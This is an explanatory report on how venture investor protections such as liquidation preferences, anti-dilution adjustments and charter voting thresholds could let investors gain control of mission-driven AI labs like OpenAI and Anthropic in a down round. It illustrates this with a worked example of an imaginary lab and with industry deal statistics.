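# Down-Round Investor Protections and Control of Mission-Driven AI Companies

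## How a venture-funded AI lab is owned and governed

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares, and it has funded the growth of many companies that train large AI models. Investors negotiate terms that protect them if the company does badly. These include a first claim on the proceeds if someone buys the company cheaply, extra shares if the company later sells stock for less than they paid, vetoes over certain decisions, and seats on the board. Lawyers developed these terms for ordinary start-ups, whose owners broadly agree that the goal is to make the shares worth more.

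OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each profess a public mission to develop AI safely and beneficially, and each has given a body other than its investors power over the company to protect that mission. Such a legal arrangement is a *mission structure*, and a board member appointed under it is a *mission director*. While money is plentiful, a lab can satisfy its investors without weakening its mission structure. When it needs money urgently, it may be unable to do both. Which rights then let investors change who controls the lab?

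### Shares, rounds and prices

Founders and employees mostly hold *common stock*, ordinary shares that pay out last if the company is sold. Investors buy *preferred stock*, which carries payment, conversion and voting rights that common stock lacks. *Venture Capital 2025* (Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual American form as convertible preferred stock with a liquidation preference, which means that its holders receive a set amount from a sale or winding-up before common holders receive anything.

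For control, the important word there is "convertible". A holder may swap a preferred share for common stock, at first normally one for one, and company documents usually count votes *as-converted*, that is, as if every preferred holder had already made the swap. (The ratio can change. A cheap later round is one of the things that changes it, in the preferred holders' favour.)

A company sells preferred stock in rounds, typically a year or two apart, and each round usually creates a new series (seed, Series A, Series B and so on) with its own price and rights. The company and its investors first agree on what the company is worth before the new cash arrives, its *pre-money* value. Dividing that by the number of existing shares gives the price per share, and adding the new cash gives the *post-money* value. If a company with 80 million shares agrees on a pre-money value of $4 billion, each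 share costs $50, an investment of $1 billion buys 20 million new shares, and the post-money value is $5 billion. The press reports the post-money value, which somewhat overstates the company's worth because it prices every share, including common stock, as though it had the rights of the newest preferred share.

### The charter and the contracts beside it

A funding round begins with a term sheet, a short summary of the deal. Mancero (2021) notes in *Founders’ Cheatsheet* that most of a term sheet is not legally binding, but its main terms on money and control are hard to reopen later. So for a company short of cash, much of the bargaining is over before the lawyers draft the full contracts.

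The most important of those documents is the *charter*, or certificate of incorporation, a public filing that sets the rights of each class of stock. Most American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, and their lawyers often work from templates from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the investors' trade body. Under the NVCA's template charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, each common share carries one vote, but common stockholders' voting, dividend and liquidation rights are subject to the rights of preferred stockholders.

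Beside the charter stand several private contracts. When it revised its templates, NVCA (2024) listed four of them:

- The stock purchase agreement covers the sale of the new shares itself.
- The investors' rights agreement usually gives investors regular financial information and, for the larger ones, a right to buy part of any later round. Bennett and colleagues note that if one holder of this right passes, the others may take up its portion, so a nervous investor's share of a rescue can go to a bolder one.
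- The voting agreement commits its signatories to vote for directors whom particular groups have chosen. It often contains a *drag-along right* too, an obligation to support a sale of the company that specified groups have approved.
- The right of first refusal and co-sale agreement deals with founders and other holders who want to sell their own shares.

How well a right is protected depends partly on which document contains it. The charter binds every stockholder, including those who never signed anything, and if the company acts without a consent that its charter requires, the act is void from the beginning, as Mancero explains. A contract binds only its parties, and if one of them breaks it, the others have to go to court for damages or an order. The security of a mission director's seat therefore depends partly on which document grants it and who can amend that document.

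### What the board decides and what stockholders decide

Directors hire and dismiss the people who run the company. They also approve budgets, borrowing and new share issues, and negotiate mergers. Stockholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, chiefly charter amendments, mergers, the sale of substantially all the company's assets, and dissolution.

To amend the charter, the directors must first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable, and then ask the stockholders to approve it. Stockholders cannot pass an amendment on their own, so if the board opposes one they want, they have to change the board first.

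Almost every sizeable funding round requires a company to amend its charter. A charter can let the board create new series of preferred stock on its own ("blank check" preferred), but the NVCA's template charter describes this as unusual in a venture-backed company and omits it. Without that power, a new series requires an amendment. The charter also caps the number of shares of each class, and the cap on common stock has to leave room for all the preferred stock to convert. Many venture investors refuse to let a company keep much spare room under that cap. A rescue at a low price requires issuing many new shares, so the company will nearly always need its board to propose an amendment and its stockholders to approve it.

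Other votes are often required too. Delaware law by default gives each class of stock a separate vote on certain amendments, although a charter can remove the class vote on the number of authorised shares. Investors also normally negotiate *protective provisions*, charter terms that forbid listed actions without the consent of preferred holders. According to Mancero, that consent often requires more than half of the preferred stock, but a lead investor sometimes asks for wording that requires the majority to include its own vote. This wording gives the lead investor a veto whatever the size of its stake.

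If mission directors have a majority on the board, they can stop a funding round by declining to propose it. This power is more useful the longer the lab can operate without the money.

### Three kinds of mission structure

A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. The PBC form does not change stockholders' power to elect the directors.

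A *controlling nonprofit* is an organisation without owners that has the power to appoint the directors of a for-profit company. The OpenAI Foundation has this power over OpenAI Group PBC, in which investors own shares.

A *trust holding special shares* owns a class of stock used mainly to elect some or most of a company's directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the outcome. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of the board.

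Both OpenAI and Anthropic combine these, since each is also a PBC. The combination is sensible because the directors of a PBC decide how to carry out its duty to consider its mission, and they owe their seats to the investors if investors elect the whole board.

### Down rounds and how common they are

A *down round* is a sale of new shares at a lower price per share than an earlier round. A company's total valuation can still rise in a down round if it sells enough new shares. For example, a company with 100 million shares that last sold stock at $50 a share was worth $5 billion on paper. If it now sold 500 million new shares at $10 each, its post-money valuation would be $6 billion, but the price of its earlier investors' shares would have fallen by 80%.

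About one venture deal in ten is a down round in a typical year, according to Walker (2025) in *The Dreaded Startup Down Round Is Beginning to Fade*, published by Carta, which makes software for keeping start-ups' share registers. The proportion roughly doubled after interest rates rose in 2022. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports a peak of 22% in 2023 and 11.4% in the first quarter of 2026. The *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) from the law firm Cooley reports that 7.7% of the 162 financings the firm handled in the third quarter were down rounds, compared with 12% in the second.

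Fortune (2025), citing data from the research company PitchBook, reported in August 2025 that 15.9% of that year's deals so far had been down rounds, the highest share in a decade. Carta's figure was already falling by then. A year later, PitchBook's figure for flat and down rounds combined was 13.1%, the lowest since 2022, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026). The two sets of data differ on which years were bad, but both show 2026 as a good one.

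The figures differ even more for later rounds, which are the closest match for a large AI lab. Fenwick's *Q3 2025 Venture Beacon* (2025) reports that down rounds made up over 28% of financings at Series C and beyond in the third quarter of 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026) reports roughly 3% at Series B and beyond for the second quarter of 2026. The two reports cover different sets of deals, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap reflects a recovery.

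All of these counts also omit companies that never closed a new round, including many of those in trouble. On Forge, a platform where holders resell private shares, stock in companies that last raised money in 2021 trades at a median discount of 59.1% to the price of that round, according to The Next Web's coverage of PitchBook's report. Brex, a fintech firm from that era, lost more than half its peak value without a down round when Capital One bought it for $5.2 billion, down from $12.3 billion. Companies that want to leave the private market on good terms also have few exits. NVCA (2026) counted 18 public listings in the third quarter of 2026, against 992 private companies worth $1 billion or more.

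These headline figures don't include a separate down-round rate for AI companies. Fortune reported that 29.3% of the down rounds in 2025 were in PitchBook's broad AI category, which is different from the share of AI rounds that were down. If AI companies made up about 41% of all deals, as they did among Cooley's clients in the third quarter of 2026, then about 11% of AI deals in 2025 were down rounds, compared with 19% of other deals. This rough estimate combines two datasets from different years, so it deserves little weight. It is consistent with valuations in 2026, which rose between rounds by a median factor of 2.2 for AI companies and 1.6 for other companies.

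The largest labs have not been close to a down round. *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) records a $122 billion round for OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion and a $30 billion round for Anthropic at $380 billion. OpenAI next raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, after first seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). It had aimed to raise $30 billion, according to *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд* (2026), in which the Russian newspaper Kommersant summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting that attributed the shortfall to investors' cooling interest in AI during a sell-off of technology shares. The valuation still rose by almost half. This suggests that a lab can raise far less than it wants while its valuation is rising, and a lab that spends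 this heavily might feel pressure to accept investors' terms some time before any down round appears in the statistics.

### An imaginary lab

Charters are long and differ from company to company, so a simple example makes each right easier to explain. Suppose an AI lab has 100 million shares. Founders and employees hold 60 million as common stock. Early investors bought 20 million preferred shares at $10 each, and Series C investors later bought 20 million at $50 each in the $1 billion round described above. Each preferred share converts into one common share. The table excludes employee options and any special shares tied to the mission structure.

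| Holders | Shares | Price paid | Money invested | As-converted votes | Value at $50 a share | Value at $10 a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (founders and employees) | 60 million | – | – | 60% | $3 billion | $600 million |
| Early preferred | 20 million | $10 | $200 million | 20% | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Series C preferred | 20 million | $50 | $1 billion | 20% | $1 billion | $200 million |
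| Total | 100 million | | $1.2 billion | 100% | $5 billion | $1 billion |

Three of the lab's five directors are mission directors. The lab now needs another $1 billion, and its best offer is $10 a share.

At that price the lab must issue 100 million new shares, as many as it has issued so far. Its pre-money value is $1 billion, a fifth of the valuation at which the Series C investors bought. The early investors are back at the price they paid, while the Series C investors have lost 80% on paper, so the two groups of preferred holders enter the negotiation with different grievances. Each group holds 20 million shares, so if the charter requires consent from more than half of the preferred stock, each has a veto.

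Before the deal, founders and employees have 60% of the as-converted votes, enough to win an ordinary stockholder vote even if every investor opposes them. After it, they have 30%, the new investor has 50%, one share short of a majority, and the investors in each earlier series have 10%. Investors' combined share of the votes rises from 40% to 70% in a single closing. The post-deal figures exclude any adjustment for the lower price, which would reduce the founders' and employees' share further.

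The three mission directors keep their seats after the financing closes, because buying ordinary preferred stock does not give investors the right to fill those seats. If the charter protects the seats, investors who want to remove the directors need a charter amendment, which the board cannot propose unless at least one mission director agrees. The financing also needs the agreement of at least one mission director, but the new investor can require the mission directors to give up their seats as a condition of investing. If they refuse, they must find $1 billion elsewhere.

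## Liquidation preferences and who is paid first in a sale

Instead of accepting $10 a share, the imaginary lab's directors could sell the whole company. Each shareholder's payout would then depend on the preferred holders' liquidation preferences. Under these preferences, two people with the same number of shares can receive very different sums, which also affects who wants a sale.

Creditors are paid before all stockholders, who divide whatever remains, and a large AI lab can owe a great deal. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that help Anthropic pay for its chips, on which interest compounds at 9% instead of falling due in cash. If all $42 billion stayed outstanding for five years, the debt would grow to about $65 billion. The imaginary lab has no debt.

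### The greater of two amounts

Preferred stock in its usual American form is *non-participating*: a holder can take the preference or a common stockholder's share of the proceeds, but not both. Under the template charter from NVCA, each preferred share receives the greater of these amounts:

- its original price times an agreed multiple, plus any dividends that the board has declared but not yet distributed
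- what it would receive if it converted into common stock just before the sale

A share that cost P, with a multiple of m and no dividends outstanding, pays out the larger of m × P and V, the amount each common share receives.

V depends on which series convert, which in turn depends on V. The template deals with this by treating every series as converted if it would gain from converting. To work this out by hand, one starts with the series that has the smallest preference per share, since it is the first to gain from converting, and moves upwards. Some charters leave the choice to each holder, who then has to guess what the others will do.

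Suppose the lab's two series of preferred stock each carry a 1x preference and rank equally. The early investors' preference is then $200 million and Series C's is $1 billion, for a total of $1.2 billion.

| Sale price | Early preferred | Series C | Common | Per common share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | $200 million | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $1.8 billion | $200 million | $1 billion | $600 million | $10 |
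| $2 billion | $250 million | $1 billion | $750 million | $12.50 |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | $50 |

In a $1.2 billion sale, the preferences use up the whole price, and founders and employees receive nothing for their 60% of the shares. Every dollar above that goes to them until the price reaches $1.8 billion. At that price, Series C takes its $1 billion, which leaves $800 million. If the early investors convert, they and the common holders split this across 80 million shares and receive $10 a share. The early investors paid $10 a share, so they are indifferent between converting and keeping their preference.

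In a $2 billion sale, they convert and receive $12.50 a share. Series C keeps its $1 billion preference, because converting would give it a fifth of the price, or $400 million. It gains from converting only if the company sells for more than $5 billion.

### Multiples, participation, rank and dividends

Investors can negotiate a higher multiple. If Series C had a 2x multiple, its claim would be $2 billion, and a $2 billion sale would leave nothing for common stock. Series C would not convert until the sale price passed $10 billion.

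Holders of *participating* preferred stock do not have to choose between the two amounts. They take their preference first and then share the rest with common holders as if they had converted. If both series were participating in the $2 billion sale example, their holders would first take $1.2 billion. The remaining $800 million would be split among all 100 million shares, at $8 each.

| $2 billion sale | Early preferred | Series C | Common |
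|---|---|---|---|
| Non-participating | $250 million | $1 billion | $750 million |
| Participating | $360 million | $1.16 billion | $480 million |

Participation costs the common holders $270 million here. It can also hurt other investors. In a $5 billion sale, the early investors would receive $960 million with participation and $1 billion without it, because they lose more to Series C's participation than they gain from their own. Some charters cap the total a participating share can receive, and its holder converts to common stock once that is worth more than the cap.

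The order in which investors are paid matters when the sale price is too low to cover all their claims. In a $1 billion sale, equally ranked investors would divide the price in proportion to their claims, so Series C would receive $833 million and the early investors $167 million. If Series C ranked first, it would receive the full $1 billion. Common holders receive nothing in either case, so the ranking affects only how the investors divide the money.

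An investor who funds a rescue has good reason to insist on being paid first. If the lab accepted $1 billion at $10 a share and the new stock ranked equally with the old, preferred claims would total $2.2 billion against a post-money value of $2 billion. A sale at that value the next day would return $909 million to the new investor and nothing to the founders and employees, whose stock the round had just valued at $600 million.

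Dividends can enlarge the claim. With *non-cumulative* dividends, preferred holders receive a dividend only if the board declares one, and young companies rarely have the spare cash. *Cumulative* dividends build up whether or not the board declares them, and a charter can add the unpaid total to the preference. At a simple 8% a year, Series C's claim would grow from $1 billion to $1.4 billion in five years, and its holders would convert only in a sale above $7 billion.

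Most American companies avoid all of these. Morrison Foerster's *Looking Beyond Silicon Valley* (2025) describes a 1x, non-participating preference as the American standard, although tougher terms may become more common when a company is in distress or its investors come from outside traditional venture capital. Accruing dividends are more typical of later-stage private equity and the life sciences. (In mainland China, by contrast, investors tend to get multiples of 1.5x to 1.75x, and participation is more common than not.)

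Fenwick found liquidation preferences above 1x in fewer than 4% of deals in the third quarter of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Wilson Sonsini found participation rights in 3% of preferred stock financings, and senior liquidation preferences in 16% of financings at Series B and later.

The mild terms of 2026 are a poor guide to what a lab would face if it needed money when investors were nervous, because down-round terms have sometimes been much harsher. According to Wilson Sonsini, investors obtained participation in 36% of down rounds in 2022 and 38% in 2023, but in only 8% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. The firm's *Private Company Financing Trends* shows senior preferences in 79% of down rounds in 2011 and uncapped participation in 46%.

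### When a merger counts as a liquidation

Companies seldom dissolve while they still have something valuable to sell, so charters extend the preference to a *deemed liquidation event*, a transaction that triggers the same payout without dissolution. The NVCA's template charter applies this term to a merger that leaves the existing stockholders without a majority of the combined company, and to a sale or exclusive licence of substantially all the company's assets. The company has no power to carry out such a merger unless the merger agreement divides the price in the order the charter sets.

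A down round is not on the list, so the lab could sell half its votes to a rescue investor at $10 a share without owing any preferred holder a payout. The template's drafters also advise against listing sales of shares by stockholders, because the company may be unable to control them. A deal in which a buyer hired most of a lab's researchers and took a non-exclusive licence to its models might also fall outside the definition, depending on what the lab had left.

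After an asset sale, the money goes to the company, not directly to its stockholders. Under an optional clause in the template, if the company does not dissolve within 90 days, a specified proportion of the preferred holders can make it use the proceeds to buy back their shares at the liquidation amount. Until it has done so, it can spend the proceeds only on certain expenses. Under this clause, mission directors could not sell a lab's products and put the proceeds into safety research unless the preferred holders let them.

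The same proportion of preferred holders can agree in advance that a transaction will not count as a liquidation, which waives their priority over common stock. In the $2 billion sale, every share would then receive $20. The early investors would gain $150 million and Series C would lose $600 million. If a waiver required approval from more than half of the preferred stock, Series C could block it with its 50%.

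Buyers often hold back part of the price until the company meets targets (an *earn-out*). The template applies the payout order to the money available at closing, then again to the total when the later payment arrives. Suppose a buyer offers $1.2 billion at closing and $800 million if the lab meets its targets. Series C receives its full $1 billion at closing. If the lab meets the targets, $750 million of the later payment goes to common holders and $50 million to the early investors. Series C therefore has no financial stake in the targets, and the founders and employees bear almost all of the risk that the lab misses them.

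### Selling now or waiting

Series C investors are indifferent to much more than earn-outs. They receive $1 billion at any sale price from $1.2 billion to $5 billion, so they gain nothing if the lab becomes more valuable within that range, but they lose money if the price falls below $1.2 billion.

Suppose the lab has an offer of $2 billion today. If it waits a year, it has an even chance of selling for $5 billion or for $400 million. The average outcome is $2.7 billion, so waiting is better for the stockholders as a whole (ignoring the delay).

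| Average payout | Sell now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Early preferred | $250 million | $533 million |
| Series C | $1 billion | $667 million |
| Common | $750 million | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $2 billion | $2.7 billion |

Series C should take the offer, because it would receive $1 billion if the gamble succeeded and only $333 million if the gamble failed. The common holders should wait, because waiting doubles their average payout. The early investors should also wait, because they paid so little per share that they would convert to common stock in any good outcome. Investors therefore don't all want the same thing from a sale, and those who paid the highest price have the most reason to want an early, safe one.

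Common holders have the opposite bias, which can be just as harmful. If the best offer were $1.2 billion, they would receive nothing from it, so they would prefer almost any gamble, including one that would probably destroy the company. Founders' preference for waiting is therefore not evidence that they are protecting the mission, since they may have nothing left to lose. The Trados case in Delaware arose from a sale that left common stockholders with nothing.

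Mission directors need not share either bias. The cover of Anthropic's offering document, *Form S-1* (2026), states that the special shares the LTBT uses to elect directors have no economic rights. The trust would therefore receive nothing from a sale at any price. This makes its trustees less likely to favour a sale for the money, but it also means that none of the sale proceeds are reserved for the mission.

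A preference gives Series C a motive to seek a sale, but to bring one about, Series C also needs votes, board seats or a contractual right to make others cooperate.

### Why headline valuations are too high

The newest investors' protections make a post-money valuation too high. Suppose the imaginary lab's Series C investors paid $50 a share, expecting a sale at either $2 billion or $5 billion with equal odds. They would receive $1 billion in both cases, so $50 was a fair price for their shares. But the company was worth $3.5 billion on average, so its $5 billion headline valuation was 43% too high. Common stock was worth $31.25 a share on average, so $50 overvalued it by 60%.

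Gornall and Strebulaev did a much more careful version of this exercise in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (2020). They took the terms of each class of stock from legal filings for 135 American unicorns (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion) and used the price of the latest round to estimate what each class was worth. Reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and for 14 companies they were more than 100% above it.

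The 2017 working paper by Gornall and Strebulaev attributes the overvaluation to protections for recent investors, who ranked ahead of all other investors at 32% of the companies. At 24% they could veto a public listing at a low price, and at 14% they were guaranteed a return if the company listed. Common stock had none of these protections and was overvalued by 58%. After correcting for these terms, the paper values 65 of the 135 companies at less than $1 billion.

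Gornall and Strebulaev's main example is the payments company Square. Its Series E investors had a first claim to $15.46 a share in a sale and a right to at least $18.56 a share in a public listing. The price they negotiated included those promises, so it is a poor measure of what an employee's common share was worth.

These estimates come from a model, and they describe companies that raised money a decade or more ago, often on harsher terms than are usual now. The direction of the error is more certain than its size. In a crisis, employees who have valued their equity at the headline price may learn only when a buyer makes an offer how much of the company's remaining value belongs to others.

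### Anthropic's private rounds

Anthropic raised money on about the mildest terms that preferred stock normally carries. Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists a 1x, non-participating preference for every series from A to H, all ranking equally. The 6% dividend is non-cumulative, so undeclared dividends add nothing to the preference.

Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion in Series H, its last private round, at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. About $59.5 billion bought shares at the full price of $589.01. The rest bought shares at $20.93 and $50.48, and these cheaper shares make up 62% of the shares in the round. They probably came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into stock on terms agreed earlier. Nolan (2026) reports that Amazon held part of its stake in such notes, and $50.48 is exactly 10% below the Series E price of $56.09, which looks like a conversion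 discount. The liquidation preference on these shares is only what they cost, so their holders would convert them to common stock in almost any sale and have much the same interests as common holders.

For investors who paid $589.01 a share, the preference starts to matter as soon as the company is worth less than $965 billion. Preferences on all the preferred stock total $118 billion by Forge's figures, or about 12% of the valuation, so Anthropic's value would have had to fall by 88% before common holders were left with nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives a higher total of $141 billion raised, which may include notes or later investments. If all of that carried a 1x preference, the value would have had to fall by about 85%.

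The preferences would have affected common holders well before that point. The table below applies the payout rule to Forge's figures, assuming about 1.64 billion shares (the number implied by the valuation) and ignoring debt.

| Sale price | Fall in value | Full-price Series H share | Common share | Common share if no preferences existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $965 billion | 0% | $589 | $589 | $589 |
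| $483 billion | 50% | $589 | $275 | $295 |
| $193 billion | 80% | $589 | $68 | $118 |
| $118 billion | 88% | $589 | $0 | $72 |

If the value halved, the preferences would cost common holders only about 7% of what they would otherwise receive. If it fell by 80%, they would cost them 42%. Investors who bought at or near full price in the last three rounds would then take more than half of the proceeds while holding about 19% of the shares. Any debt would leave common holders with even less, because creditors are paid before shareholders.

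The full-price Series H investors would have received the same amount from a sale at any price between $118 billion and $965 billion, so they had no financial interest in a higher price within that range. But they held only about 6% of the shares and could not have carried a vote on their own. Their preference was also temporary, because preferred stock normally converts into common stock when a company lists, and Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

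## Anti-dilution terms and how a lower share price moves votes

Anti-dilution terms take effect as soon as a down round closes, unlike liquidation preferences. They increase the number of common shares each preferred share converts into, which gives earlier investors more votes and a larger share of any later gain at no cost to them.

### The conversion price

Under NVCA's template charter, each preferred share converts into a number of common shares equal to its original price divided by its *conversion price*. The two prices start out equal, so one preferred share initially converts into one common share. Series C investors paid $50 per share, and their conversion price is $50. If the conversion price fell to $25, each Series C share would convert into two common shares. Because preferred holders vote as-converted, each share would also carry two votes from that day, even if its holder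 never converted it. Its liquidation preference would stay at $50.

The conversion price falls when the company issues shares for less than that price. The imaginary lab's $10 round therefore triggers an adjustment for Series C but not for the early investors, whose conversion price is already $10. The board has to approve the round, but the adjustment then follows automatically.

A *full ratchet* cuts the conversion price all the way to the new issue price. Series C's would fall to $10, each share would convert into five, and its 20 million shares would count as 100 million, as if its holders had invested their $1 billion at $10 in the first place. The size of the new round makes no difference. If the lab sold only 1 million shares at $10, raising $10 million, Series C would still get its 80 million extra votes, and founders and employees would drop from 60% of the votes to 33%. (Some ratchets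 expire on an agreed date.)

A *weighted average adjustment* takes the size of the round into account. The template's formula is:

CP2 = CP1 × (A + B) / (A + C)

- CP1 is the conversion price just before the new issue, and CP2 is the price just after it.
- A is the number of common shares outstanding before the issue, counting all preferred stock as converted and all outstanding options as exercised.
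- B is the number of shares that the new money would have bought at CP1.
- C is the number of shares that the company actually issues. (It has nothing to do with Series C.)

For the lab, A is 100 million. The new $1 billion would have bought 20 million shares at $50, so B is 20 million, and C is 100 million. CP2 is therefore $50 × 120/200, or $30. Each Series C share converts into one and two-thirds common shares, and the whole series converts into 33.3 million.

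B × CP1 and C × the new price both equal the money raised, so CP2 is the average of the old conversion price and the new issue price, weighted by A and C respectively: (100 million × $50 + 100 million × $10) / 200 million = $30. A small issue gives the new price little weight, so if the lab raised only $10 million, Series C's conversion price would fall to $49.60.

This version is *broad-based* because A includes nearly everything. A *narrow-based* formula uses a smaller A, which puts more weight on the new price. Bennett and colleagues describe one that leaves out options and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). The lab in the example has neither, so leaving them out would change nothing. NVCA's drafters note that a narrow formula can also leave out the preferred stock. In the example, A would then be 60 million and Series C's conversion price would fall to $25.

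### The lab's votes after the round

| Adjustment | Series C conversion price | Series C shares, as-converted | Common | Early preferred | Series C | New investor | All investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 20 million | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Broad-based weighted average | $30 | 33.3 million | 28.1% | 9.4% | 15.6% | 46.9% | 71.9% |
| Narrow-based, common stock only | $25 | 40 million | 27.3% | 9.1% | 18.2% | 45.5% | 72.7% |
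| Full ratchet | $10 | 100 million | 21.4% | 7.1% | 35.7% | 35.7% | 78.6% |

The new shares alone raise the investors' share of the vote from 40% to 70%. The usual weighted-average adjustment adds only about 2 points to that, while a full ratchet would instead add about 9.

Those extra points matter if they carry investors past a voting threshold. Suppose the lab's charter lets holders of 75% of all votes approve a change to its mission structure. (While it was private, Anthropic let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change its trust.) With a full ratchet, the investors could reach 75% without any votes from founders or employees. Under the other three outcomes they could not, and none of the four would give them more than 85%.

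Even with the ratchet, the investors would all have to agree. Series C and the new investor would together have 71.4%, so the early investors could decide the matter with only 7%, as could a few employees who thought the change would save their shares.

A larger round can shift as many votes to investors as a ratchet would. For investors to reach 75% of the votes, the lab would have to raise $600 million at $10 a share if Series C had a full ratchet, about $1.24 billion with a broad-based weighted average, and $1.4 billion with no adjustment. Reaching 85% would take $2.2 billion, about $2.7 billion and $3 billion, respectively. A lab that spends billions of dollars a year could therefore lose a supermajority protection in a round at a low share price, even if none of its investors had anti-dilution rights.

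The adjustment also moves votes between investors. If protective provisions require consent from more than half of the preferred stock, counted as-converted, then without an adjustment the new investor could consent alone, with 71% of the preferred votes. With a full ratchet, the new investor and Series C would each have 45%, so either would need another investor's votes. Morrison Foerster notes that NVCA advises drafters to consider this effect when setting a threshold that covers several series.

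Anti-dilution terms would also change Series C's incentives in a sale. After the round, with no adjustment, its holders would give up their preference and convert only if the lab sold for more than $10 billion. That threshold would fall to $6.4 billion with a weighted average and to $2.8 billion with a full ratchet. The ratchet would therefore give Series C a reason to care about the price between $2.8 billion and $10 billion, a range where it would be indifferent with no adjustment.

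### Rights that dilution cannot reach

Dilution reduces a holder's percentage of the total votes, so it does not affect rights that do not depend on that percentage. If a trust like Anthropic's LTBT owns a special share that elects three of a lab's five directors, it still elects three after the lab grows from 100 million shares to 280 million. An investor's right to fill a particular board seat also survives dilution, unless the right lapses when the investor's stake falls below a set level.

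A mission body that relied on ordinary shares for control would be much worse off. Suppose a foundation controlled the lab through 51 million of its 60 million common shares, which carried 51% of the votes. After the $10 round it would have 25.5% of the votes, or 18% if Series C had a full ratchet, and the other stockholders could outvote it in any election of directors.

A special share can still be vulnerable to a charter amendment. If holders of a set percentage of all votes can approve a change to the share's rights, dilution makes that approval easier to get, although the board would still have to propose the amendment. Giving the special share a separate class vote on such changes avoids this problem, because the trust still holds the entire class after the company issues new preferred stock.

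### Why new investors demand waivers

The new investor in the example agreed to put in $1 billion for half of the company, but gets only 36% if Series C has a full ratchet. The ratchet gives Series C about 26 more points of the vote. The new investor loses the most, at 14 points, while the founders and employees lose 9 and the early investors lose 3.

The new investor could ask for a lower price so that it still ends up with half. But a lower price triggers a larger adjustment, which then requires an even lower price. With the broad-based weighted average, Series C's adjustment at $10 brings the number of existing shares to 113.3 million, and dividing the $1 billion pre-money value by that gives $8.82. This is less than the early investors paid, so their conversion price falls too. Recalculating gives $8.56, and the price eventually settles at $8.46. At that price, the founders and employees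 hold 25.4% of the votes and investors hold 74.6%, just short of the 75% threshold.

With a full ratchet, the calculation never settles on a positive share price. The ratchet entitles Series C to $1 billion worth of shares at whatever price the new investor pays. The whole lab is worth only $1 billion before the new money arrives, which leaves nothing for the other 80 million shares, so each recalculation pushes the price closer to zero. More generally, an investor who insists on a fixed pre-money value can price a round only if that value exceeds the total invested by holders whose full ratchets have been triggered. Otherwise, someone has to accept less favorable terms for the round to go ahead.

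New investors therefore often make a waiver a condition of the deal. Under the template, holders of a specified proportion of the preferred stock can waive the adjustment by written notice to the company. The drafters choose whether that proportion is of all the preferred stock or only of the affected series. At the lab, Series C could block a waiver under either version, because it owns exactly half of the preferred stock. If the early investors owned slightly more than half and the charter required a simple majority of all preferred stock, they could waive Series C's adjustment over its objection. They would have good reason to, since the adjustment dilutes them as well.

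At $10 a share, Series C's stake would be worth $200 million on conversion if its holders waived their anti-dilution protection, compared with $333 million under a weighted-average adjustment and $1 billion under a full ratchet. They might still agree to a waiver if the lab would otherwise run out of cash, or if they got something in return. The new investor might also insist on a pay-to-play term, which strips rights from existing investors who do not contribute to the round.

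Under these terms, mission directors vote on the round but have no say in the waiver. The round's effect on the lab's voting thresholds may depend on a bargain between two groups of investors.

### Share issues that do not count

Some low-priced share issues don't trigger an adjustment. The template exempts stock and options granted to employees under an approved plan. It also offers optional exemptions for shares issued to lenders, suppliers, owners of acquired companies, and partners in research, licensing and other strategic deals. Specified directors usually have to approve these issues, and the charter may cap the number of shares.

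These exemptions could matter a great deal to an AI lab because chips and computing are among its largest costs. A lab whose charter contained them could pay a cloud provider partly in stock, at a price well below the last round, without giving Series C extra votes. The cloud provider would still get votes if its stock carried them.

Options and convertible notes count from the day the company issues them, as if their holders had already exercised or converted them in full. If the conversion terms are still unknown, for example because they depend on a valuation cap, the adjustment happens once it can be calculated. The template also excludes automatic anti-dilution changes to other securities, because otherwise two sets of anti-dilution terms could trigger each other endlessly.

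### How rare full ratchets are

Few American companies now grant a full ratchet. Wilson Sonsini found ratchets in 0% of its 2025 deals (to the nearest percent) and broad-based weighted averages in 100%. In the first half of 2026, the figures were 1% and 98%. WilmerHale's *2026 Venture Capital Report* (2026) lists full ratchets in none of the first rounds that the firm handled in 2025 and in 3% of later rounds, where the share had not exceeded 3% in any year since 2021.

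Wilson Sonsini recorded no ratchets in its clients' down rounds in any year from 2021 to 2025, even though participation returned when money was scarce in 2022 and 2023. The samples are small, and the figures describe the terms of newly issued stock, whereas a down round triggers terms that investors negotiated earlier. But ratchets were just as rare in up rounds over those years, so few companies are likely to have one from an earlier up round.

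Bennett and colleagues also confine full ratchets to very rare, distressed situations. A lab with a single desperate round behind it might be in exactly that position the next time it needed money. (Practice differs abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, narrow-based formulas are the most common in Germany, where some deals include full ratchets.)

### Automatic conversion at a listing

Under the template, all preferred stock converts into common stock just before the closing of a public offering that meets an agreed minimum price per share and raises an agreed minimum amount. Holders lose their liquidation preferences, charter vetoes and any right to future adjustments, but they keep the benefit of past adjustments because the conversion uses the conversion price then in force. The extra votes that Series C gained in a down round would then come from common shares, which its holders could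 keep or sell.

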